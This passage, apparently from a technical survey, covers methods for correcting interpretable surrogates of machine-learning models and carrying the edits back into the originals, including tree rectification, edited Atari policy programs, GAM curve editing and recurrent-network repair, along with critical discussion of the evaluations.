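| above 20, at most 30 | either | no | −1 + 1 = 0 | refuse | refuse |
| above 20, at most 30 | either | yes | −1 + 1 = 0 | refuse | **approve** |
| above 30 | no | no | −1 − 1 = −2 | refuse | refuse |
| above 30 | no | yes | −1 + 2 = 1 | approve | approve |
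| above 30 | yes | no | 1 − 1 = 0 | refuse | **approve** |
| above 30 | yes | yes | 1 + 2 = 3 | approve | approve |

The ensemble therefore approves exactly the customers who earn more than 30 and have a permanent position. The salary bands and the two yes/no features allow 12 kinds of customer, and the models disagree on three of them. Two of these kinds earn between 20 and 30 and have a permanent position, one with a repaid loan and one without. The third earns more than 30 and has repaid a loan but has no permanent position.

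Suppose a customer earns 25, has repaid a loan and has a permanent position. The small tree approves the application, but the ensemble refuses it. The program looks for an abductive explanation, a set of the customer's characteristics that guarantees the ensemble's refusal. "Salary not above 30" is enough, because the first tree then gives −1 and the second gives at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed 0. This explanation becomes the rule "if the salary is not above 30, refuse".

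Only one approving leaf in the small tree is open to customers with such a salary, the one for people who earn more than 20 and have a permanent position. The program changes it to "refuse". Every leaf for salaries up to 30 now refuses, so the tests on that side disappear and the tree shrinks from 11 nodes to 7:

- If the salary is not above 30, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the customer has repaid a loan, approve.
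- Otherwise, approve only if the customer has a permanent position.

The same rule also corrects the decision for customers in this salary band who have not repaid a loan. The third disagreement remains until a customer it affects applies. The program can then add the rule that the ensemble refuses everyone without a permanent position. Both answers to the question about the earlier loan would then lead to the same test, so that question is no longer needed. The resulting tree has two tests and matches the ensemble on every customer.

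Every rule obtained in this way is true of the ensemble for all inputs. Two such rules never conflict, so their order does not matter, and no correction can create a new disagreement between the tree and the ensemble. Fidelity therefore can't fall, for any distribution of inputs.

An explanation with fewer conditions covers more inputs and may reduce the number of corrections needed later. Finding one with no unnecessary conditions is NP-hard for boosted trees, so Audemard and colleagues use a type of explanation that can be computed in polynomial time but may include unnecessary conditions.

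### Results on 13 tasks

Audemard and colleagues tested the method on 13 yes/no classification tasks. For each, they trained a boosted ensemble on 70% of the data and ten decision trees on random parts of that data. They then went through the other 30%, and whenever a tree and the ensemble disagreed about a record, they extracted a rule from the ensemble and rectified the tree. They continued until no disagreements remained.

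They compared this with retraining. For each disagreement, the program generated a small sample of artificial inputs that the same explanation covered, labelled them with the ensemble's output, removed any contradictory training records and trained the tree again. The table shows medians for six tasks, with starting trees whose depth had been tuned for accuracy:

| Task | Agreement at the start | Corrections until 100% | Nodes at the start | Nodes at the end | Agreement after as many retrainings |
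|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodegradation | 86.8% | 42 | 30 | 57,826 | 76.3% |
| Bank | 90.8% | 125 | 408 | 9,322 | 94.0% |
| Contraceptive choice | 82.6% | 69 | 24 | 1,200 | 86.2% |
| Breast tumour | 66.3% | 29 | 148 | 603 | 84.9% |
| COMPAS | 93.3% | 38 | 63 | 193 | 92.0% |
| CNAE | 98.8% | 5 | 41 | 65 | 99.7% |

Retraining did not reach 100% agreement with the ensemble on any of the 13 tasks, and on six it left the tree further from the ensemble than at the start. Retraining for a later correction can undo an earlier one. But retraining kept the trees small, and after a single correction it was ahead of rectification on seven tasks, behind on four and level on two. When the COMPAS trees started without a depth limit, one retraining raised agreement from 86.3% to 99.6% with 314 nodes, while rectification needed 71 corrections and 465 nodes to reach 100%. A user who can accept a few disagreements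 would be better off with the retrained tree in that case.

The comparison also leaves out an obvious baseline, a tree trained on the ensemble's predictions from the outset. The starting trees were trained on the true labels, so this baseline might have begun much closer to the ensemble.

Rectification was far quicker than retraining. All the corrections on the bank data took about 4 seconds, compared with 52 minutes for retraining. One rule can also resolve many disagreements. The COMPAS tree and the ensemble initially disagreed on 125 held-out records, and 38 rules were enough to bring them into agreement.

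The trees grow because the program may have to add a rule's tests under many leaves, and later rules add more tests under the leaves this creates. On the biodegradation data, the first correction raised the depth from 3 to 29, which suggests a rule with more than 20 conditions. Simplification limits the growth but can't always prevent it, since some ensembles have no small equivalent tree. A person could still follow the CNAE tree, which has 65 nodes, but not the biodegradation tree, which has 57,826.

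Large trees are still useful for automated analysis. For 100 random inputs per task, Audemard and colleagues timed how long a program took to find an abductive explanation with no unnecessary conditions. The program took at most 0.62 seconds on average using the corrected trees, but using the ensemble it exceeded a three-minute limit for 54 of the bank inputs and 85 of the contraceptive inputs. However, an explanation found using the tree is guaranteed to hold only for the tree, and it can be false for the ensemble where the two still differ.

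### Why 100% agreement is not equivalence

The evaluation measured agreement on the same 30% of records that triggered the corrections. The method stops when the tree agrees with the ensemble on all of them, so the final score is 100% by construction. The bound for a sample without disagreements does not apply, because the method used these records to build the tree.

In the loan example, if the held-out data contained no customer who earned more than 30 and had repaid a loan but lacked a permanent position, the first rule alone would bring agreement to 100%. The tree would still approve such customers against the ensemble's decision. The biodegradation tree reached its final size by correcting 42 disagreements among about 316 records, while its ensemble tests 242 conditions. The tree may well still disagree with the ensemble on some combinations of those conditions. The study did not include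 a separate set of records to measure how many disagreements remain in practice.

Audemard and colleagues acknowledge that the final tree is not, in general, equivalent to the ensemble. They intend to correct the tree only when a disagreement turns up in use, and to stop when the tree becomes too large. They suggest comparing each gain in agreement with the growth in size, but leave the stopping rule to future work.

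### Rectification in PyXAI

PyXAI is a Python library for explaining and correcting tree-based models. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) describe the library as suited to users who are not machine-learning specialists. A user who disagrees with a prediction passes a set of conditions and the correct label to the `rectify` function, which returns a corrected model of the same kind.

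PyXAI's *Rectification for Decision Trees* applies it to a loan tree of the same shape, with the tests for a repaid loan and a permanent position swapped. This time, a bank employee supplies the rule that refuses applicants who earn up to 30. The program first adds a test under each of the three approving leaves, increasing the tree from 11 nodes to 17. It then removes redundant tests, using the fact that anyone who earns more than 30 also earns more than 20, and merges identical branches, which leaves 7 nodes.

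PyXAI's *Rectification* page lists only decision trees and random forests with yes/no outputs as supported models. Support for boosted trees and for more than two classes is still in development, and the *Release Notes*, which run up to version 2.0.0, list neither. But PyXAI can explain boosted trees, so it can use rules drawn from them to correct a single tree.

If an explanation is wrong, the rule built from it is wrong too. In a 2025 paper, other researchers reported many incorrect explanations from PyXAI. In *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, the PyXAI team confirmed and fixed one bug, which occurred when a forest's trees were evenly split between "yes" and "no". They attributed the other discrepancies to different definitions of an explanation.

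### Corrections that are not rules

Some requirements apply to a whole population without determining which individual decisions should change. In *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests*, Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2020) present FairRepair, a tool for one such requirement. The requirement is that, for any two groups, such as men and women, the lower approval rate must be at least a chosen fraction of the higher one, for example 80%.

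Suppose a tree approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the women's approval rate must be at least 80% of the men's. The smallest change that meets this requirement is to approve 18 more women, which raises their rate to 48%. FairRepair calculates this minimum first and lets the user set a higher limit, such as 1.2 times the minimum, which here allows 21 changes. It then splits the tree's paths by group and uses a constraint solver to choose which leaves to flip. If the only suitable leaf contains 25 women, flipping it would exceed the limit, so the tool splits the leaf with a further test and tries again.

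FairRepair finds a repair whenever one exists, and took under five minutes on average for decision trees on a dataset of 48,842 people. The repaired tree is guaranteed to meet the fairness requirement only on that dataset, so the groups' approval rates can diverge again if the applicants change. Many repairs can satisfy the same requirement, and the solver rather than the user determines who benefits. The repaired tree can also treat a man and a woman with otherwise identical records differently, which lending law may forbid.

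A correction can also start from examples. *Editing Boolean Classifiers* (Schwind, Inoue and Marquis, 2023) studies how a classifier should change when an expert supplies cases it should accept. The paper adapts its postulates from belief revision, the branch of logic that studies how to change a set of beliefs when new information arrives. Rago et al. (2024) propose using belief revision for feedback that users give as rules.

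In the example that Schwind and colleagues use, a bank approves only customers who have a high income, own their home and have no debts. It also records whether they have repaid an earlier loan, so there are 16 possible profiles, and the bank approves two. An employee is certain that two further profiles deserve a loan. Neither has a high income, and each meets only one of the bank's three conditions. Schwind and colleagues' postulates allow very different responses:

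| Way of editing | Profiles approved afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add only the two new profiles | 4 |
| Forget the old policy and approve only the new profiles | 2 |
| Approve everyone as close to the old policy as the new profiles are | 14 |
| Approve everyone | 16 |

The first gives the same result as rectification. The third extends the correction to similar customers, which may be what the employee wants, but the result depends on how the program measures similarity. Here it approves anyone who meets at least one of the three conditions. Rectification does not extend corrections by similarity, so the user has to state which customers the correction should cover.

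### Conflicting and mistaken rules

Coste-Marquis and Marquis illustrate a conflict with a deliberately odd model. It grants loans to high-income customers who have not repaid an earlier loan and to low-income customers with debts. Alice, a bank employee, supplies two rules: low-income customers with no debts should get a loan, and customers who have not repaid an earlier loan should not.

Both rules cover a customer with a low income, no debts and no repaid loan. If Alice submits them together, they cancel out for this customer, and the old decision to refuse the loan stands. If she applies them one after the other, the later rule overrides the earlier one, so the customer gets the loan if the rule that grants it comes last. PyXAI's function takes one rule at a time, so the order in which a user enters conflicting rules can decide the outcome. A program can detect such conflicts in advance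 by checking whether any possible input meets the conditions of two rules with opposite labels, but someone who knows the business still has to decide which rule should take precedence.

After both corrections, the model grants loans only to low-income customers who have repaid an earlier loan. It still refuses high-income customers who have repaid one, because neither of Alice's rules covers them and rectification leaves mistakes in place where no rule applies.

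Rectification also applies a mistaken rule in full. A second example in PyXAI's guide uses the COMPAS data on re-offending. A tree wrongly predicts that one person will not re-offend, and the explanation is that the person has no prior offences, has a score factor of 0 and is not under 25. The example then assumes that everyone with these characteristics should get the opposite prediction. Rectifying the tree with this rule reduces it from 1,079 nodes to 619, and it now predicts that all such people will re-offend. The example demonstrates the function, but the rule would be absurd as a policy, because one person's re-offending is no reason to expect it from everyone over 25 with a clean record.

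Rules mined from data can also be wrong. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, mine rules that hold without exception in a dataset and use them to correct trees and forests. A rule that covers only a few records can easily hold for all of them and still fail on several new ones.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis assume that the user's rules are more reliable than the model, and leave faulty rules to future work. For now, the user has to catch a faulty rule before applying it. A bank, for example, could list the past applicants whose decisions a proposed rule would reverse and check their repayment records. This would not help with applicants the bank had refused, because it never found out whether they would have repaid.

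## Editing the readable version and using it in place of the model

The simplest way to apply an edit is to run the edited representation instead of the original model. The bank extracts a tree, changes a leaf, tests the result and uses the tree to make decisions from then on. If the tree matched the original model exactly before the edit, as the six-leaf tree matches the committee, only the edited decisions change.

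Replacing the ensemble with an edited surrogate also changes every decision that the extraction failed to reproduce. Suppose the bank decides 200,000 applications a year, the new debt rule reverses 2% of those decisions, and the surrogate agrees with the original ensemble on 97% of the rest. Deploying the edited surrogate changes the 4,000 decisions the officer wanted to change and about 5,900 others. Adding a check for high debt in front of the original ensemble would change only the 4,000. Replacing the ensemble makes sense if the other changes are harmless, if the officer wants to change logic that such a check can't change, or if the bank no longer wants to depend on a model that nobody can read.

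Several experiments with this approach concern policies, models that repeatedly choose an action, for example in a video game. The usual measure of a policy is its return, the total reward it collects in one run of the task. Two policies can choose different actions and still earn the same return, so a program that matches a network's return may have low fidelity to the network.

### From a game-playing network to a Python program

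Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, present INTERPRETER, which turns a trained policy into a short program:

1. Describe each moment of the game by the coordinates of the objects on the screen instead of by pixels. Drop coordinates that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this reduces the number of features from 172 to 54.
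2. Add the difference between every two features, so that a single test can ask how far the ball is above the paddle.
3. Record which action the network chooses in many situations, and fit a decision tree with a limited number of leaves to these choices.
4. Let the tree play. Record what the network would have done in the situations the tree gets into, add these records to the data and fit a new tree. Repeat until there are ten trees, with 10,000 moves recorded for each.
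5. Keep the tree with the highest return, write it as nested "if-else" statements in Python and merge redundant branches.

The fourth step deals with errors that add up over many moves. One mistake can put the tree in a situation that the network never reaches, so data from the network's own play would contain no examples of how to recover.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks' returns on six of eight Atari games but fell short on Tennis. They matched the networks on two of four simulated robots and failed to control the other two, Hopper and Walker2d. The differences in step 2 were essential on the Atari games, where no tree that tested single coordinates came close to the network. For Tennis, Kohler and colleagues extracted one program for each side of the net and added a test that chooses between them. This combination did better than a single program of the same total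 size.

### Correcting two Atari programs

The manual for Seaquest tells the player to rescue divers, but the game gives the network points for shooting enemies and none for each diver it saves. The network therefore learned to shoot and did not bring the divers it had picked up to the surface, and the extracted program did the same. Kohler and colleagues added two lines at the top of the program:

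```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the original agent. The added lines come first in the program, so they override everything below them, much like a rule added by rectification. While their condition holds, the submarine rises without shooting or dodging. The edit corrects the program's goal, not how closely it imitates the network, so extracting a new program from the same network would bring the old behaviour back.

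The fault in Pong is harder to notice. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.9% correlated, and one of the program's six conditions tested the paddle instead of the ball. The correction changes one word:

```
if Enemy.y <= 0.25:    # before
if Ball.y <= 0.25:     # after
```

In the normal game, the edited program did as well as before. In a modified version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, only the unedited program did worse. A surrogate can rely on a variable that the original model never used, so the faulty line does not prove that the network uses information about the opponent. This makes no difference to someone who deploys the program, because the program has replaced the network.

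### Five edits to a synthesized program

People who did not build a program can sometimes improve it with a few changes. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, using programs for Karel, a simulated robot that walks around a grid and handles markers. A search had found the programs by trying candidates and keeping those that earned more reward, rather than by imitating an existing model.

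Three people with programming experience, but no knowledge of Karel's language or tasks, each edited three mediocre programs. They had 30 minutes per program and an interface that showed the robot's movements and the current score. They first changed up to five statements, then started again with a limit of three:

| Task | Original score | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
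| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The average gain was 125% with five edits and 97.1% with three. FourCorner accounts for much of this because it started from a very low score. With five edits, it gained 268%, while the other two tasks averaged 53%. Practice also raised the results with three edits, since everyone had already worked on the same program.

The original FourCorner program turned on the spot about 30 times and placed a single marker. One edited version added a "move" statement and two loops, so that the robot repeated the same sequence four times, taking nine steps, placing a marker and turning right. This earned the full score. But nine steps fit only a grid of that size, and on a larger one the robot would stop short of the corners. The participants were trying to raise a score on a particular task, and the experiment did not test whether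 they could change one behaviour without affecting the others.

### Accepting an edit only if the return holds up

A program can also make the edits and test each one by running the policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) uses this approach to shorten trees extracted with the method of Kohler and colleagues. Its main algorithm counts how often the policy visits each node and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the pruned tree and accepts the change only if the average return is high enough. If not, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

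Let $R_0$ be the return of the tree before any pruning and $R_{i-1}$ the return after the last accepted change. The user chooses the largest drop allowed in one step, $\delta$, and the share of the original return that the tree must always keep, $\varphi$. For positive returns, the next tree must reach at least

$$R_{\min} = \min\big\{\max\{R_{i-1} - \delta R_0,\ \varphi R_0\},\ (1-\delta)R_0\big\}$$

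Suppose $R_0 = 200$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varphi = 0.7$. Each step may then lower the score by up to 10 points, but no tree may score below 140. The next tree therefore needs at least 170 if the last one scored 180, and at least 140 if it scored 145. If a lucky change raised the score to 230, the next tree would still need only 190, so one good result does not block all further pruning.

Ringer and Tokic call this a non-inferiority test. In medicine, such a test checks whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin, allowing for chance variation in the results. The pruning algorithm only compares an average with a limit. It also repeats the comparison many times, so a harmful change has many chances to pass by luck.

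On LunarLanderContinuous, in which the policy lands a spacecraft, pruning gave these results, among others:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

The 32-leaf tree is 97% smaller than the first tree and keeps 87% of its return. It did much better than the tree with 121 leaves, and removing one more leaf lowered the return by 38 points. These swings suggest that the averages are noisy, so someone who picks the 32-leaf tree because it scored well should measure it again on fresh runs before using it.

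In some tasks, extracting the tree reduced performance more than pruning it could. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the unpruned tree scored 5,023 points and the network 8,898, although Kohler and colleagues had reported that far smaller programs matched a network on the same robot. Their results evidently depend on the details of the extraction or the particular network.

A test based on return checks only what the reward measures. It might wrongly reject the edit to Seaquest, because a submarine that keeps surfacing has less time to shoot. It can also pass a harmful edit, such as pruning a rarely visited branch that handles an emergency, if no emergency occurs during the test runs.

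### Redrawing a curve

In a generalized additive model, each feature contributes to the prediction through a curve of its own. For a yes/no outcome with probability $p$, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j)$$

The left side is the log odds, which rise as $p$ rises, and $c$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a curve that a person can look at and redraw. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built an editor for such models called GAM Changer. The user selects part of a curve and drags it up or down, or applies one of several operations. Doctors on the team used them on two models, one that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis and one that predicts which patients will die of pneumonia:

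| Operation | Effect on the selected part | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolate | replaces it with a straight line between its ends | removed a peak in sepsis risk at a temperature of about 96°F |
| Make monotone | makes it only rise or only fall, with as little change as possible | removed small dips in sepsis risk at 104 to 105.5°F |
| Align | sets it to the value at one end | gave pneumonia patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones |
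| Delete | sets its contribution to zero | removed a reduction in pneumonia risk for patients with asthma |

Patients with asthma in the data did die of pneumonia less often, probably because they received care earlier. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have denied them that care. Removing a pattern that exists in the data usually lowers accuracy on past records, so that accuracy is a poor guide to whether such an edit is right.

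GAM Changer has several safeguards. After every change, it recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected range and for any chosen subgroup, such as women. It also lists the features in which the affected patients differ most from the rest. It records every edit in a history with a note of the reason. Users can undo any edit and must confirm all of them before saving. When the doctors raised the risk for patients over 100, the editor showed that the edit covered 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded, disproportionately women, and that two of the 28 now counted as false alarms. Wang and colleagues warn that these safeguards cannot stop someone from building a harmful bias into the model.

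Deleting a feature's curve may not remove all of the feature's effects. Both medical models also included ten terms for pairs of features. If one of those pairs included asthma, its term would remain until someone edited it too. The hospital planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use, but the study reports no results for patients.

Developers usually train additive models directly on the data, as they did here, instead of extracting them from another model. The edited model is then the only model, so there is no extraction error. Wang and colleagues used boosted trees to fit the curves. Their models stay readable although they are ensembles because each tree, apart from those for the pair terms, uses a single feature, and all the trees for a feature add up to one curve.

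### Overriding one-question trees

*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) imitates an existing model with decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. It uses AdaBoost, which adds one stump at a time and concentrates on the cases that earlier stumps got wrong. The stumps' weighted vote determines the prediction. The user sees how fidelity rises with the number of stumps and chooses how many to keep.

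For a model that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant, three stumps reached a fidelity of over 97% and 11 stumps reached 100%. These figures come from the training data, so they don't show that the stumps match the model on new patients. The task was also easy. On a diabetes dataset, eight stumps reached a fidelity of just over 90%. The tumour model was a boosted additive model of the kind that GAM Changer edits, chosen because it produced fewer rules than a random forest or an ordinary boosted ensemble.

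One of the three tumour stumps used a score from 0 to 1 for how irregular the cells' shapes were, and voted "benign" if the score was below 0.15. The histogram showed more benign than malignant tumours between 0.2 and 0.25, so Chatzimparmpas and colleagues moved the threshold to 0.25. This put several benign tumours on the correct side but also some malignant ones on the wrong side. A doctor might well reject the edit for that reason. The doctors who edited the sepsis model preferred false alarms to missed cases.

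DeforestVis shows results on separate test cases after each change. One of the five experts interviewed for the study pointed out that these cases stop being a fair test once users adjust thresholds to get them right. The deployer then needs another set of records that nobody has looked at. The edits also change only the stumps, since the tool can't transfer them to the original model.

Of these systems, only DeforestVis began from an ensemble, and none began from a recurrent network:

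| Work | Starting point | What people or programs edit |
|---|---|---|
| Kohler and colleagues | non-recurrent policy networks | a tree written as Python code |
| Trivedi and colleagues | no model, only a reward | a program with loops |
| Ringer and Tokic | non-recurrent policy networks | a decision tree |
| Wang and colleagues | no earlier model, only data | curves |
| Chatzimparmpas and colleagues | a boosted additive model | weighted stumps |

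### How far one edit reaches

Editing a leaf changes the output only for inputs that reach it. When the officer edited the committee's tree, for example, the decision changed for only one kind of applicant. In a game, even an edit this small affects what happens later, because a different move leads to different situations.

An edit to code inside a loop or a shared subroutine applies every time that code runs. In the edited FourCorner program, changing "nine steps" to "eight" shortens all four sides of the robot's walk. This saves work if the correction is needed everywhere, but introduces errors if it is needed in only one place.

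An edit to a curve affects everyone whose value lies in the redrawn range. It shifts their log odds by the same amount, but their probabilities by different amounts. If asthma lowered the log odds by 0.5, deleting that effect would raise a patient's risk from 50% to 62%, or from 4.7% to 7.6%, depending on the patient's other features. Moving a stump's threshold changes its vote for everyone whose value lies between the old and new thresholds, but the decision changes only where the other stumps do not outvote it.

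Changing one transition in an automaton can affect many more inputs, because every later step depends on it. In the automaton for an even number of 1s, suppose an analyst changes one entry so that reading a 1 in the state Odd keeps the automaton in Odd instead of returning it to Even. Any sequence that contains a 1 now ends in Odd and is rejected. Of the 1,024 sequences with ten symbols, 511 change from accepted to rejected.

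The doctor who wants to undo the effect of a cancelled prescription would have to make an edit of this kind. By the time the cancellation arrives, the prescription has moved the automaton to another state, say from "low risk" or "uncertain" to "high risk". The cancellation should return the automaton to the state it would have been in without the prescription, but "high risk" doesn't record which state came before it. The doctor first has to split "high risk" into two copies, one for each previous state. If other entries can arrive before the cancellation, the automaton must track both its actual state and the state it would be in without the prescription. For an automaton with 20 states, that makes up to 400 pairs.

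## Carrying an edit back into the original model

Replacing the original model with the edited version makes sense only if the user doesn't need whatever the extraction missed. Otherwise, the user has to carry the edit back into the original model. For tree ensembles with yes/no outputs, rectification does this exactly by rewriting every tree to conform to the new rule. For recurrent networks, writing an edit back is much harder than extracting the readable version.

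One difficulty in carrying an edit back is that an automaton does not determine a network's weights. Renumbering 100 hidden units gives 100!, or about $10^{158}$, weight settings with identical behaviour, and networks that calculate differently can also match the same automaton. Extraction starts from one known setting, but writing back requires choosing a setting, and the automaton contains no information about which to choose.

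The automaton also leaves out part of what the network does, and weights set from the automaton alone would lose that part.

The network may have no clear place to make the change. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) trained a state-space model (a recurrent model that updates its hidden state by a linear formula) to imitate an automaton. The model got every test sequence right, but its hidden states for different automaton states overlapped in a two-dimensional projection. They may be separate in other dimensions, but an analyst would have to find the boundaries before changing what happens in one automaton state.

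An engineer can put the edited rule in a wrapper around the model, retrain the model on data that agree with the edit, or set its weights directly.

### Rules around an unchanged model

A check in front of the model is enough for a simple ban, such as the debt rule, but it works less well when the user wants to change one condition among many. In an example from *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021), a bank approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree, then lowers the age limit to 26. A check that approved everyone who met the new rule would ignore the many other features the model considers.

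Daly and colleagues change the model's input instead of its output:

1. A program extracts if-then rules that approximate the model's decisions.
2. The user edits a rule, here from "age above 30" to "age above 26". The program stores both versions.
3. If the model refuses a 28-year-old who meets the new rule, the program changes the age to a value just past the old limit, such as 31, and runs the model again.
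4. If the model approves the altered application, the bank approves the real one.

The model treats the 28-year-old like an otherwise identical 31-year-old, and may still refuse the applicant for other reasons. If a user instead raises the limit from 26 to 30, the program sets the age of applicants between the two limits to 25. For a category such as education, it substitutes a different value.

This "soft" version does not guarantee that the edit holds, because the extracted rule only approximates the model, whose real age threshold might be 33. In the "hard" version, the rule's label is final, so the edit always holds, but the model's other features no longer count for the applicants the rule covers. Both versions leave the weights unchanged, and decisions stay the same for applicants covered by neither the old nor the new rule. Only the hard version fully meets the principle of "always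 honoring feedback", which *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lists for such systems because users may stop giving feedback if the system disregards it.

Daly and colleagues tested both versions on four public datasets with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. A program simulated the user's corrections with rules learned from the complete dataset, including the test records, so the corrections may have been better than a real user's. Soft rules raised accuracy between retrainings. They usually did better than hard rules, except on tic-tac-toe, where strict rules determine the right answer.

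Soft rules did worse when the model had learned too little. When a tic-tac-toe model was trained on 20% of the data and never updated, soft rules applied to it fell behind an ordinary model as soon as the ordinary model was retrained on more data. When the starting model had seen 2% of the data, retraining on newly labelled examples quickly overtook the soft rules, but the hard rules quickly overtook retraining. Moving an input past the rule's threshold achieves nothing if the model's own boundary lies elsewhere. Daly and colleagues suggest retraining the model when the soft and hard versions start to diverge. They also assume that the user's rules never conflict, which becomes less likely as edits accumulate.

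A similar method works for a recurrent network. When a cancellation arrives, a program could delete both the prescription and the cancellation from the patient's record and run the network again from the beginning. The output would be the same as if the prescription had never been entered, and the outputs for all other records would not change. The doctor may need an automaton to discover the fault, but can correct it without one. This works because the doctor wants the network to ignore certain entries. If the doctor wanted to change how the network combines the entries it does read, it may be impossible to do so by altering the input.

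### Retraining on data that agree with the edit

The bank could instead relabel every past applicant with more than £10,000 of debt as refused, then retrain the model. Teso and colleagues list a method, FROTE, that also incorporates edited rules by changing the data. The user doesn't have to know which weights to change, but retraining may also change other decisions.

*RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a state model of a recurrent network to decide which data to add. It groups the network's hidden states, much as k-means does, starting with one group and adding more until the members of each group mostly lead to the same output. It then records which training examples contained each symbol in each state. *RNNRepair* uses the state model only to locate the cause of an error and does not edit it.

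One network read the sentence "Just noticed who gave that lulz" and wrongly switched from "positive" to "negative" at the last word. No training sentence had contained "lulz" in that state. RNNRepair inserts such a word into positive training sentences at points where the network is in the same state, and then retrains the network. The table shows the share of errors corrected when each word went into 5 or 45 sentences:

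| Dataset | Errors | Sentences per word | Random sentences | Sentences chosen by RNNRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 23 | 5 | 43.6% | 50.0% |
| Toxic comments | 23 | 45 | 61.4% | 81.8% |
| Sentiment | 115 | 5 | 26.1% | 30.4% |
| Sentiment | 115 | 45 | 60.9% | 65.2% |

Random insertion also corrected many errors, so much of the benefit came from simply adding the missing word. The method also assumes that the new word doesn't change a sentence's true label. If the word is an insult, retraining would teach the network to accept it.

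For errors that have no single cause in the input, the program compares whole paths through the states. Xie and colleagues trained an LSTM to read handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time and chose 23 images that it misread in all seven training runs. The program looked for correctly labelled training images with similar paths, then rotated and shifted them. It kept the results whose paths were closer to the misread image's path than the misleading examples' paths were. Adding 161 of these images to the training data corrected an average of 50.9% of the errors across 50 retrained networks. Adding 161 random variations corrected 18.7%, and retraining on the original data alone corrected 5.7%. Only five of the 23 images were read correctly by all 50 networks.

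Retraining therefore doesn't guarantee the corrections it aims for, and RNNRepair does nothing to protect other outputs. The main results cover only inputs that the networks had got wrong. A hospital that used the method would have to measure separately whether retraining made the intended changes and whether it preserved other outputs.

### Protecting the other outputs during retraining

*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds some protection with CBM-HNMU, a method for image classifiers. The method first picks out the classes that a network most often confuses, such as certain flowers. It then fits a simple linear formula that approximates the network's outputs for these classes, using scores for concepts in ordinary language, such as "shade of purple". A program finds the concepts that most often count against the right class or in favour of a wrong one and sets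 their weights to zero.

The network then trains on the outputs of a "teacher", which combines the edited formula with a frozen copy of the original network. If $\Gamma$ is the set of confused classes, $P_{\text{old}}$ the original network's probabilities and $Q$ the edited formula's, the teacher gives class $k$ the probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(k) = \begin{cases} r\,Q(k) & \text{if } k \in \Gamma \\ P_{\text{old}}(k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r = 1 - \sum_{k \notin \Gamma} P_{\text{old}}(k)$$

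Suppose the original network gives two flowers it confuses a total probability of 70%, and the edited formula splits that total nine to one. The teacher then gives them 63% and 7%, and leaves the other 30% unchanged.

Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of network and dataset, by 0.17 to 2.64 percentage points. The choice of concepts explains only part of the gain. When Xiong and colleagues removed concepts at random in six of these combinations, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average, compared with 0.7 points for the chosen concepts. The gain was much smaller when they edited all the classes at once.

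The edits carried over only in part. One network had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea because of a feature at the centre of the flower. The edited formula gave this feature no weight, but after retraining, its score in the network fell only from 0.11 to 0.05.

The frozen copy didn't fully prevent retraining from changing predictions for the other classes either. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, retraining corrected 34 of one network's errors, and nine of these involved none of the edited classes. For two other networks, the same was true of 20 of 59 corrections and 23 of 51. These counts leave out any right answers that became wrong.

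### Writing transitions into the weights

Setting a network's weights directly can guarantee that an edit takes effect, if the network has the right structure. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for extracting rules and other symbolic knowledge from models and 117 for inserting it into them. Christian Omlin and Lee Giles worked on both extraction and insertion for recurrent networks in the 1990s.

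Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, give every state of an automaton its own hidden unit. The unit is close to 1 when the automaton is in that state and close to 0 otherwise. One further unit holds the output. The update rule is the one given earlier for recurrent networks, with a bias $b_i$ added for each unit:

$$h_i(t) = \sigma\Big(b_i + \sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_j(t-1)\, x_k(t)\Big)$$

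As before, $x_k$ is 1 only for the current symbol. Every bias is $-H/2$, which keeps a unit near 0 unless a weight switches it on. The number $H$ sets the strength of the rules. A transition from state $j$ to state $i$ on symbol $k$ needs at most three weights:

- $W_{ijk} = +H$ switches on the unit for the new state.
- $W_{jjk} = -H$ switches off the unit for the old state.
- $W_{0jk}$, the weight to the output unit, is $+H$ if the new state accepts and $-H$ if it rejects.

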